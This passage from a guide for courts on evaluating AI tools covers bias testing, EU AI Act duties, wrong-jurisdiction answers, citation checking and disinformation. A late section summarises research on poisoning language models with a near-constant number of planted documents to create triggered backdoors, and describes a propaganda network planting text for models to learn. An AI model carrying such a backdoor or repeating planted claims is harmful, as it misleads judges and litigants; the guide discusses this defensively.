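In both groups, the tool catches 80% of incomplete applications and wrongly flags 10% of complete ones, so by that measure it is fair. Yet a flag is three times as likely to be wrong for a first-language applicant, and second-language applicants get nearly twice as many flags. The supplier could adjust the tool to make its flags equally reliable for both groups, but its error rates would then differ. An imperfect tool of this kind can't equalise both error rates and the reliability of flags when the groups contain different shares of incomplete applications.

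The dispute over COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, was about this conflict. The program's maker argued that a high score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Critics pointed out that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high scores more often than white defendants.

A tool can also be equally accurate for two groups and still be plainly biased. Hu and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women when the correct sentence is 150 for both. Its error is 50 months for each group, but the sentences it predicts for women are twice as long.

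The error rate a court weighs most should depend on who the error harms. A wrong flag delays an applicant and may make them miss a deadline, so a court should probably give most weight to the share of complete applications that the tool wrongly flags. It should also find out why one group submits more incomplete forms, because the cause may be unrelated to the tool, such as a badly translated form.

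The law sometimes requires decision-makers to consider a personal attribute. An asylum seeker's nationality determines which country's conditions matter, and Canada's Criminal Code tells sentencing judges to pay particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders. In such cases the tool's answer should change when the attribute does, and a summary that leaves out an offender's Indigenous background fails the test. Hu and colleagues excluded some offences from particular comparisons for this reason, since a defendant's occupation can be legally relevant to a charge of accepting bribes. Before testing starts, a lawyer should mark, for each detail and type of case, whether changing the detail ought to change the answer.

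### Whether the proposed remedies work

When a tool fails, the supplier may offer a model trained on local law. CEPEJ favours such models because words like "consideration" and "prejudice" have special legal meanings that general tools may miss. The evidence from Korea is mixed. Of the four Korean-oriented models in *TriBench-Ko*, one came fourth overall and was the best of all 13 at detecting omissions, but the others finished tenth, eleventh and last. They were compared with larger commercial products, so the results can't isolate the effect of local training.

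Models can also still pick up judges' leanings from past judgments. In Hu and colleagues' test, models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to show more bias. Where sex or household registration had a significant effect, the models generally gave women lighter sentences and rural defendants harsher ones, as earlier research had found Chinese courts do. A court should therefore run the paired test on a specialised model as thoroughly as on a general one.

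Balancing the training data means adding text about groups or places that it rarely covers. This can help if a model was trained on too few examples, but having the same number of examples for each group doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A model trained on as many judgments about women as about men would still learn to suggest lighter sentences for women if women received lighter sentences in those judgments.

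The training penalties that CEPEJ mentions, known as fairness constraints, may improve one measure of fairness while making another worse, so somebody must first choose which results should be equal. They could also suppress a difference that the law requires.

A court can also replace the parties' names with neutral labels before the file reaches the tool, which is simpler and doesn't require the developer's help. In the Czech study, this cut the average gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18 points to three and narrowed it for two of the other models. It had no effect on Llama's gap, and it can't remove clues in the facts. When a parent had moved the children to Prague without consent, Claude still gave Parent2 31 points more than Parent1. CEPEJ already calls for pseudonyms on privacy grounds, so many courts would need pseudonymisation software anyway.

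Contract terms let a court keep checking the model, though they don't change it. CEPEJ's list of terms concentrates on data: deleting it on time, not using it to retrain models without permission, security audits and liability for breaches. It mentions periodic evaluations without specifying what they should measure. A court should add the right to run and publish its own bias tests, advance notice of every model change, access to the previous version during testing, and the right to end the contract if the tool fails.

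### Setting the pass mark and testing again

The court should set its pass mark before it sees any results, because people who already want the tool will find a 4% failure rate easier to accept. The mark should cover accuracy for each group, the number of changes beyond ordinary variation, and the direction of those changes. The court might require the tenancy tool to report at least 98% of the reasons in each group's statements and to show no significant lean against either group across 300 pairs. A tool that only suggests spelling corrections can have a less strict mark.

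No calculation can settle how much unfairness is acceptable, so judges and people from the affected groups should help set the limits. The court should record why it chose those limits and publish the test results even when the tool passes.

A tool that passes can go into a limited pilot. CEPEJ recommends that courts compare efficiency with and without the tool when it starts to help with routine drafting, and check decisions for bias. A pilot can also show whether judges notice and correct the tool's errors, which tests of the tool alone cannot show. For example, a court could give judges closed files, some with the tool's summary and some without, and compare their decisions.

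The court should repeat the test after every update to the model, the supplier's instructions or the documents the tool searches. It should withhold most of the test files from the supplier, who might otherwise train the tool to pass. Keeping a fixed core of cases makes results comparable over time, and adding some new ones each year covers changes in the law. If an update fails, the court needs to be able to return to the previous version the same day.

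### What the EU's AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of the judicial tools it classes as high-risk to do part of this testing. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

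The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparations in member states as reasons for changing the Act. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Suppliers therefore can't yet cite a finished set of standards as proof that a judicial tool is sound.

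Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. *TriBench-Ko* notes that the Act also requires these systems to be accurate and robust. A court that builds its own tool would probably take on the supplier's duties.

The amended Act makes bias testing easier for a court that only uses a tool. The new *Article 4a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or religion, to find and correct serious biases. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where invented or anonymised data would not work. They must restrict access to the data, record their reasons for using it and delete it afterwards. The article expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

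Paired tests with invented parties mostly avoid these restrictions. A court is more likely to need the provision when it compares error rates on real files. Even then, the article forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data, which could rule out running the files on a supplier's servers.

Before signing a contract, a court can ask the supplier for its written position on two uncertainties. Whether a tool is classed as high-risk depends on its intended use, so the supplier of a general office assistant may argue that its product is not high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amending regulation also clarifies a grace period for some existing systems, which a supplier might rely on to delay compliance. Whatever the supplier answers, the court can make the bias duties a term of any contract that runs past December 2027.

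## Making sure the answer applies the right country's law

A tool can pass a court's tests and still answer a question under the wrong country's law, often because the question didn't specify the country. Judges can prevent much of this by naming the jurisdiction (the country or region whose law applies). This improves the model's conclusion more than its citations, so judges still have to read the statute or case it cites.

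### Which country a model assumes

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on matters that governments regulate, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and removed every country name, agency and local term. They put each prompt to four US-made and three Chinese-made models, in English and in Chinese. In each language, each model answered once with no added instruction, once when told to be direct and concise, and once when told to give only one answer, for a total of 2,520 replies. One person labelled each reply by the country whose rules it mainly used, without knowing which model had written it. A second person relabelled 150 of the replies and agreed with the first label on 83.3% of them.

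When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts used China's.

| Models and language of the prompt | US law, no instruction | Chinese law, no instruction | US law, one answer only | Chinese law, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-made, English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| Chinese-made, English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 81.1% | 0.6% |
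| US-made, Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Chinese-made, Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 5.6% | 46.1% |

The language of the prompt mattered more than where the model came from. When forced to choose one answer in English, Chinese-made models picked US law even more often than American ones did, so a court can't avoid the American default just by buying a model from another country. Asking for a concise answer made little difference, but demanding a single answer removed most of the comparisons and general explanations that would have warned the reader. A judge who writes "just give me the rule" may have the same effect.

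The results also matter to courts that work with migrants. If a tribunal in Vancouver pastes a litigant's Chinese-language question into a model, the model may describe Chinese law, even though the litigant lives in British Columbia.

The prompts were bare phrases, and real questions usually contain more clues. *WildSEEK* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real English queries and found that about 9% of replies assumed an American context without saying so. With web search on, the rate was about 13%, although Gemini's own rate fell, so web search is no substitute for naming the country. Many of the queries had little to do with law, so the rate for legal questions could be higher.

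Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for a missing location or state which country they are assuming. They did not test whether naming the country in the prompt solves the problem.

### Error rates in three cities

Curran and colleagues named Los Angeles, London or Sydney in every question, yet the late-2024 models they tested still made many mistakes. Lawyers graded 900 replies, 300 for each city. They counted an error as minor if the summary was accurate in most essential respects.

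| City | Replies with any error | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

One minor error concerned a tenant's deposit in Los Angeles. The model gave the correct 21-day deadline for the landlord to return it but cited the wrong subsection of California's Civil Code. A major error concerned a defendant in Sydney who fled before trial. The model cited a real section of a New South Wales statute as giving a court the power to issue an arrest warrant, but that section lets an offender ask the Supreme Court to correct misleading information about a revoked parole order.

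GPT-4o had the widest gap between cities, making major errors in 13% of its replies for Los Angeles, 40% for London and 38% for Sydney. A court outside the United States therefore can't rely on a vendor's American accuracy figures.

Accuracy can vary as much within a country as between countries. The models described Australia's federal employment statute far more accurately than the New South Wales tenancy statute. Whole subjects showed the same pattern. The error rate was 56% for family law, which is mostly federal in Australia, and 68% for crime and traffic, which are mostly state matters. Judges should probably trust a model less when applying state or provincial law than when applying national law.

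The lawyers graded whether each model had accurately summarised the provision it cited, not its answer to the person's question, so these percentages do not show how often the models gave bad advice. A model that gave the right deadline but misdescribed the section it cited counted as wrong.

### What naming the jurisdiction fixes

A newer test, *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), measures the conclusion and the citation separately. It covers 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany, such as whether a minor's contract is binding. Each issue has seven sets of facts with no hint of the country, and the test uses these to ask 6,149 questions of three types.

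In the simplest type, the model chooses the right conclusion for one named jurisdiction from a list. In another, it chooses the option that gives the correct conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the hardest, it matches a conclusion from a pool to each jurisdiction. The model must also cite its legal sources. Its citation score is 100 if it lists exactly the right ones, and falls if it leaves any out or adds wrong ones.

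| Model | One jurisdiction: conclusion | One jurisdiction: citation score | Choosing the right set for all three | Matching each conclusion | Matching: citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 60.0 | 98.1% | 43.7% | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 60.6 | 98.7% | 86.9% | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 46.1 | 99.1% | 40.5% | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 60.6 | 99.6% | 71.8% | 48.2 |

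When one jurisdiction was named, the leading commercial models almost always chose the right conclusion, but their citations were far less reliable. This fits the results from Los Angeles, London and Sydney, where the lawyers were in effect grading citations.

The matching scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 got all three jurisdictions right in 43.7% of cases and each individual jurisdiction right in only 47% to 51%, so it got none right in at least 42% of cases. Those failures can't be explained by swapping two jurisdictions, which would have left the third correct. Some may come from the way it wrote down its answers, since it nearly always chose the correct set when shown the options. Claude's errors look more like ordinary confusion. Asking about one jurisdiction at a time avoids the problem, whatever the cause, and takes little extra effort.

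The near-perfect scores probably overstate the models' ability. Before lawyers reviewed the questions, Yang and colleagues kept only those on which GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer with matching citations. This filter removed questions that are difficult for models, and two of those three models are earlier versions of models in the table. The questions were also multiple choice, whereas judges usually need answers to questions that don't come with a list of options.

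Although all three jurisdictions are large, some models did much worse on one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right conclusion in 96.1% of Chinese questions but 72.7% of German ones. For Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a court to run on its own computers, the figures were 94.8% and 57.1%. A court that picks a small model to keep its data in-house may therefore get much less accurate answers about its own law.

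Yang and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was retrieval, using a keyword search limited to the relevant jurisdiction's legal texts. This helped the models choose the correct conclusion more often in some settings, but it brought only limited gains on a score that required both a correct conclusion and correct citations. The models still had to connect each source to the right conclusion.

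The second remedy was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Small models fine-tuned on questions from the benchmark cited the law much better, and some outperformed far larger commercial products. However, each legal issue had seven sets of facts, and Yang and colleagues put some sets in training and others in testing. A model could therefore have learned the right statute for an issue in training and met the same issue, with different facts, in the test. A court that pays for fine-tuning should test the result on legal issues that were not in the training examples.

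### Smaller and less documented legal systems

The most detailed evidence from a less studied legal system comes from Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They wrote 1,042 questions, had specialists review them, and used them to test 15 models without web access. Every prompt told the model to act as an expert in Colombian law and rely on Colombian sources.

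Scores on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. A strong model therefore reached the right conclusion most of the time when Colombia was named, though less often than when China, California or Germany was named in the other test. The two sets of questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

The models did much worse when they had to write an answer and cite the law. Of their 5,140 citations, 53.2% were to the right provision, 45.2% were to a real but wrong one, and 1.6% were to one that did not exist. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% of its citations correct, compared with 23.1% for the weakest model. GPT-5.4 also graded the citations, which could have favoured it. A legal expert and two students checked a sample, and in 91% of cases they agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether an answer contained a bad citation.

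Some of the worst answers concerned simple facts. The models often failed to identify which judge wrote a ruling, or which article of a 2022 statute on conciliation listed a conciliator's duties. Manrique and colleagues also found almost no relation between how directly an answer addressed the question and how correct it was, so the clarity and relevance of a paragraph on Colombian law give a judge very little evidence that it is correct.

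Models show a similar gap on Taiwanese law. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official examinations. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 81.0% correctly. When the models read the facts of criminal cases and had to name the provisions the court had applied, the best score was 9.9%, from a much smaller model trained on Taiwanese text. Chen and colleagues attribute its advantage to memorised judgments. Claude scored 5.7%, and about a quarter of the provisions it cited did not exist. A provision counted as correct only if the model gave the exact article and subdivision, which is stricter than a judge looking for a lead would need.

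One question that all 13 models answered incorrectly shows how a model can apply a general idea of fairness instead of a local rule. A widower gave one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a shop, then died leaving 3 million. The question asked how much the first son inherits. Eleven models answered 1.5 million, half of what was left, which seems fair because both sons had already received the same amount. But Taiwan's Civil Code treats the money for the shop as an advance on the inheritance, but not the money for study. The estate is therefore calculated as 4.5 million, and the first son inherits half, 2.25 million.

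AI-generated citations to cases may be less reliable than citations to statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that the models it tested invented or misdescribed 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned, compared with 14.8% of the laws. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and most are now old, but a judge in a small legal system should still check cited cases especially carefully.

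For many countries, there are few or no figures on how accurately models answer questions about local law. According to Manrique and colleagues, an earlier review of 41 sets of legal test questions found only six from Latin America, all from Brazil and in Portuguese. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) reported that no earlier benchmark covered legal text in Ukrainian, Polish, Czech or Lithuanian. Until they have run a local test, courts in such countries should assume that a model is less accurate on their law than published scores for American or Chinese law suggest.

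### Putting the question

Suppose a tribunal member in Sydney asks an AI tool, "How much notice must a landlord give to end a tenancy?" That question could concern any country. A better version would be: "Under the law of New South Wales, Australia, in force on 3 March 2026, how much notice must a landlord give to end a periodic tenancy? The case is before the NSW Civil and Administrative Tribunal. Name the section you rely on. If the answer depends on a fact I have not given, ask for it first."

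The region matters because tenancy law in Australia differs from state to state. The date should be the one that determines which law applies to the events, and it may be long before the hearing. Naming the court helps with procedure, since a tribunal's time limit can differ from that of a nearby court.

A court in one country may have to apply another country's law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model must distinguish between which court may hear a case and which country's law applies. If an Irish court hears a dispute over a contract governed by German law, Irish rules of procedure and German rules of contract both matter. The judge should first decide the governing law without relying on the model, then ask it about procedure and contract separately, naming the right country in each question.

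The last sentence of the Sydney question allows the model to hold off on answering. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. A reply that the tenant "generally" has 30 days to file a claim fails because it gives one deadline for everywhere and names no statute. Refusing to discuss housing law also fails. A sound reply explains that the deadline depends on the place, the lease, the date of notice and the court or tribunal.

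A judge comparing several legal systems should ask about each in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. For the same reason, a judge who finds that the model has used the wrong law should start again with the right jurisdiction instead of asking it to convert its answer.

After getting an answer, the judge should ask the model which country's and region's law it applied, and which legislature passed the statute it cited. The reply may reveal an assumption that the answer didn't state. But the reply is also generated text, and a model can label an American rule as Australian, so the judge still has to check the answer against the statute.

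### One purchase under three laws

Yang and colleagues illustrate their test with a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. Suppose she signs up for a year without telling her parents and stops paying after two months, and the company claims the remaining fees. The three laws give different people the power to decide whether the contract binds her.

| | Who can decide | If nobody acts | Provision to open |
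|---|---|---|---|
| California | The girl, who may cancel | The contract stands | Family Code, section 6710 |
| Germany | Her parents, who may consent beforehand or approve later | The contract does not take effect | Civil Code, sections 107 to 110 |
| China | Her guardian, who may ratify the contract | The contract does not take effect | Civil Code, article 145 |

These are the general rules, and each law has exceptions. In Germany, for example, a minor's purchase can be valid without further approval if the minor has fully paid for it with pocket money.

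Suppose a German judge asks a model about the girl's contract without naming Germany, and gets the answer that a minor's contract is valid until the minor cancels it. That is a fair statement of Californian law. A judge who applied it would let the company claim the remaining fees unless the girl had cancelled. Under the general German rule, there would be no valid contract unless her parents had agreed.

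The judge could expose the error by asking what happens to the contract if nobody does anything. A reply that it stands would conflict with section 108 of the German code, under which a contract made without the necessary consent takes effect only if the parents approve it.

If the model applied Chinese law, the error would be harder to detect from the conclusion alone. Chinese law also makes the contract depend on an adult's approval, so the German judge would reach much the same result. The error might do no harm until a case depended on an exception where the two codes differ, such as the pocket-money rule.

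### What repeating the question can reveal

Asking a model the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and counted how often the most common reply recurred word for word. Replies that recurred more often contained fewer errors. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every increase in repetition. This correlation appears to be based on error rates for groups of replies, so the link is probably weaker for any single answer.

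Repeating a question only a few times can fail to show that a model's answers vary. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and the opposite answer 30% of the time, there is a 37% chance (0.7³ + 0.3³) that three tries will all agree. With five tries, the chance falls to 17%. Five tries is therefore a better minimum than three for a point that could affect the result.

A model may change its answer to a legal question even when its legal analysis is sound. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three models which of two parties should win in 500 legal disputes, 20 times each. All three sometimes changed their answers. A legal expert then compared pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. In such disputes, a changed answer may mean that the law leaves room for argument. The judge should not rely on either answer,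 but may find both useful as a list of points for the parties to address.

A model that defaults to the wrong country's law can do so every time it is asked, so a consistent answer is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls wrong answers "self-consistent errors" when they keep the same meaning across 15 further samples. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) also warns that checks based on agreement between samples may miss a false claim that appears in all of them.

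Asking several different models doesn't solve this. In the Colombian test, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a judge would have had no way to tell which one.

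Changing the jurisdiction is a better way to detect a stable error. The Sydney tribunal member could ask the notice question again in a new conversation, replacing New South Wales with California. If both answers give the same number of days and the same exceptions, either the two laws agree or the place name isn't affecting the model's answer. The member would have to check the notice period and exceptions in both statutes to find out which.

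### Opening the authorities

The judge should look up every authority the answer relies on, using the government's official collection of legislation or the court's own case database. A link or quotation from the tool is not enough, since it may come from another country's law.

Finding that the authority exists settles very little. In the three-city test, the models named a law that did not exist in only 0.5% of replies, although more than half the replies contained some error. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) gives examples from Chinese law of the different ways a citation can fail:

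- The provision does not exist, as when a model cites article 1300 of a Civil Code that has 1,260 articles.
- The provision exists but says something else. A model cites article 1062 for a couple's joint debts, when it governs their joint property.
- The article is right but the paragraph is wrong, which can turn a rule into its exception.
- The source ranks too low, as when a model uses a local regulation to override a national statute.

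A search for the article number catches only the first of these. For the others, the judge has to read the provision itself, usually with the definitions and the sections on either side. In the deposit example from Los Angeles, reading it would have taken a minute and confirmed the 21 days. In the Sydney example, it would have shown at once that the section had nothing to do with arrest warrants.

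If the authority does not support the answer, the judge should discard the answer and research the point in the ordinary way. Asking the model for a better citation may produce another plausible citation for the same wrong rule.

### Signs of foreign law in an answer

Some foreign rules can be recognised from the answer's wording. The examples below are for courts in England and Wales or Australia, and a court elsewhere could make its own list from errors it has caught.

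| Sign | Example | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign legal term | "At-will employment", or "wrongful termination" in a question about unfair dismissal | The model is using American employment law |
| A foreign institution | The Internal Revenue Service in an answer about tax | The model is describing another country's system |
| A foreign currency or limit | A bank deposit guarantee of $250,000 in an answer for England and Wales | The amount may come from US law |
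| American spelling | "Labor" or "defense" in an answer about local law | The source may be American |
| A deadline with no place or statute | "You generally have 30 days" | The model may be stating one country's rule as universal |
| A familiar title with no region | "Residential Tenancies Act" | Several Australian states and Ontario have a statute with this name |

Spelling is the weakest of these signs. Models write American English by default even when they apply the right country's law, and some court staff use it too. A name such as the Internal Revenue Service is much stronger evidence, because it belongs to only one country.

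The signs are most useful for deciding which answers to question first. An answer with none of them can still be wrong, particularly after the judge has named the country, because the model may then describe a foreign rule using local spelling and institutions. The summary that misdescribed the New South Wales statute named a local Act and referred to bail in terms a Sydney lawyer would recognise, and the error could be seen only by checking the text of the section.

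## Tracing claims to find false or outdated information

A judge can check a tool's description of a statute by reading the statute. When a tool cites a web page for a fact, reading the page is not enough, because the page may well contain the claim and still be wrong. The judge also has to find out where the page got the claim and whether it is still true.

### How false claims get into an answer

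Some errors are so common in the training text that a model learns them as facts. For example, English law does not recognise "common-law" spouses, but many people in England believe that a couple gain the rights of a married couple by living together for long enough. The best current models probably get this right because lawyers and charities have published so many corrections, but mistakes that nobody has corrected are more dangerous.

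Other claims were true when the model was trained. British officials use government notes on conditions in particular countries to help decide asylum claims. Staff update these notes about every two years, and the old versions stay online in a public archive, according to the Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)* (2026). A model trained before an update has only the old version in its training data, while one trained afterwards may have both and can mix them up.

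People also plant false text, hoping that models will learn it. The best-known example is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It mostly copies material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

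A chatbot can retrieve a false page even when its model learned nothing false in training. In July 2026, testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains that the magazine had never published such a report. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video made to look like the magazine's work.

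| How the false claim got in | Effect of switching off web search | Where to start checking |
|---|---|---|
| Common error in the training text | None | An official or specialist source |
| Law or fact that has since changed | Can make the problem worse | The version that applied on the relevant date |
| Text planted for models to learn | None, once the model has learned it | Who first published the claim, and why |
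| False page fetched by retrieval | Keeps the page out | The page's own source |

England and Wales requires web access to be off in the tools it approves for judges, which deals with only the last of these.

A reader cannot tell from an answer's wording which of these happened, or whether any did, because a model produces true and false sentences in the same way. Rewriting also removes signs that would make a reader distrust the original page, such as clumsy translation or an odd web address. Lowering the temperature setting does not help either. ACCORD's *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026) points out that a model that learned a common misconception will then repeat it more consistently. ACCORD is the Austrian Red Cross unit that researches conditions in asylum seekers' home countries.

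Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because several models can repeat the same false claim. In August 2025, researchers asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Decoder reports that six of the ten repeated this fabricated story as fact. A judge who picked three of those chatbots at random would have had a one-in-six chance of three false confirmations.

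If each of three models has a 30% chance of repeating a false claim and their errors are unrelated, all three will repeat it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if they all learned the claim from the same pages, or their searches return the same pages, the figure could be close to 30%.

### What audits of chatbots have found

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, published an audit of ten chatbots. The audit found that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

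In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this figure. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and had counted some answers as failures even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

They also ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim. More often, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified, though about ten answers treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

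Nearly all the citations of Pravda appeared in answers to very specific questions that closely matched its stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations more to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, than to deliberate manipulation.

The two explanations can both be true, because anyone trying to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on topics that nobody else covers. The finding is less reassuring for tribunals than for the public. Ordinary users seldom ask highly specific questions about poorly covered topics, as the researchers note, but an asylum tribunal may do so every day, for instance to find out which militia controls the road to a particular village.

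Later audits used different false claims and different chatbots.

| Date | Test | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | NewsGuard, ten chatbots | 18% |
| March 2025 (published) | Sadeghi and Blachez, ten chatbots, Pravda claims | 33% |
| April 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, four chatbots, Pravda claims | 5% |
| August 2025 | NewsGuard, ten chatbots | 35% |
| January 2026 | NewsGuard, eleven chatbots | Over 28% |
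| July 2026 | NPR, six chatbots | About 25% |

The rise from 18% to 35% overstates how much less reliable the chatbots' answers became. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) also found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. The share of given answers that were false therefore rose from about 26% to 35%. If the rest were correct, the share of questions answered correctly also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent news but also exposed them to unreliable pages. The company's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered only ten false claims, so a small change between audits means little.

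The July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard is the most informative. The testers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Some of the remaining answers were muddled rather than wholly false. The summaries that search engines show above their results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time.

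However, the chatbots were less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a false story entirely unchallenged, so a judge who switches from a chatbot to a web search is not necessarily safer.

All these percentages come from questions about known falsehoods, so they don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in general. Google complained that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. A broader European Broadcasting Union study of chatbot responses about the news found major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in one out of five, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI not a reliable source of news, EU media study says* (2025).

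Models also differ in how well they resist Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models using 75 questions in three languages. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which may have helped Claude, although disinformation experts validated the grading. A court could include similar questions in its own test of a tool.

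### How little planted text may be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a bigger training collection did not dilute planted text. The number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed nearly constant, even though the largest model was trained on about 43 times as much text as the smallest.

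The experiments planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Planting a backdoor is different from training a model to repeat a false claim as true, particularly when thousands of other pages contradict the claim. The result is more worrying for obscure subjects, where no such pages exist.

Text that a government repeats often enough leaves traces in commercial models. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed them 3–10% of the time. Messing repeated the test and found that newer models completed the phrases far more often. A completed phrase shows that the text got through the developers' filters, but not that the model's answers support the text's message.

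Invented court cases could spread in a similar way. The 284 Canadian judgments that mention faulty use of AI are in the same databases as other rulings, and some of them presumably name the invented cases. A search for one of those names would then find a real judgment, and a retrieval tool could pass on the name without the judge's warning. It is unclear how often this has happened. Anyone checking a case should open the text of the case itself rather than rely on a mention of it in another ruling.

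### Country information in asylum cases

Asylum decisions depend heavily on background facts, such as whether a government jails members of a certain party. Applicants often can't prove these facts on their own, and a mistake about them can send someone back to danger.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has built two AI tools for the officials who decide asylum claims. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the ministry's country notes, and Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts. The first has been in full use since July 2025 and the second since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*. The group argues that generated summaries can leave out important facts.

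The Home Office published results from its pilots in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In late 2024, 50 officials used the search tool and 30 worked without it. By their own records, the users saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and 5% were not. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

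Confidence in the search tool does not show that it was accurate, and the evaluation does not include figures on how often the tool misreported a note. Specialists did check every interview summary, and they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete before officials could use them. The finding that summaries did not lower the quality of decisions therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check. The pilots were also too small to test fully for different effects on different groups, according to the evaluation.

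A minister told Parliament in 2026 that expert testing of the search tool was continuing (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*). Outsiders can learn little about the pilots beyond the published summary. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information, ruled that the ministry could withhold further material about the evaluation of the pilots (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

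Searching only official notes excludes the Pravda network's websites, but the answers then have the same limits as the notes. Each note leaves out events after its cut-off date, and the ministry warns that an event missing from a note may still have happened. The ministry also says that staff may have used AI to develop the notes, with a human editor reviewing the result, so an official may be reading an AI summary of a text that AI helped to write.

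ACCORD is working with asylum authorities in several countries on standards for such tools. Its first transparency requirement is that users can trace all information back to its sources. ACCORD considers AI easier to control when it processes documents researchers have already collected than when it searches for new ones, though a search may find information that would otherwise be missed.

When documents in different languages contradict each other, a model may favour one partly because of the language it is written in. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found a bias against Russian-language information in models from both China's region and the West, and a tendency to favour Chinese. A tribunal with sources in several languages should ask the tool to list where the sources conflict, and decide for itself which to believe.

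### Splitting the answer and finding each source

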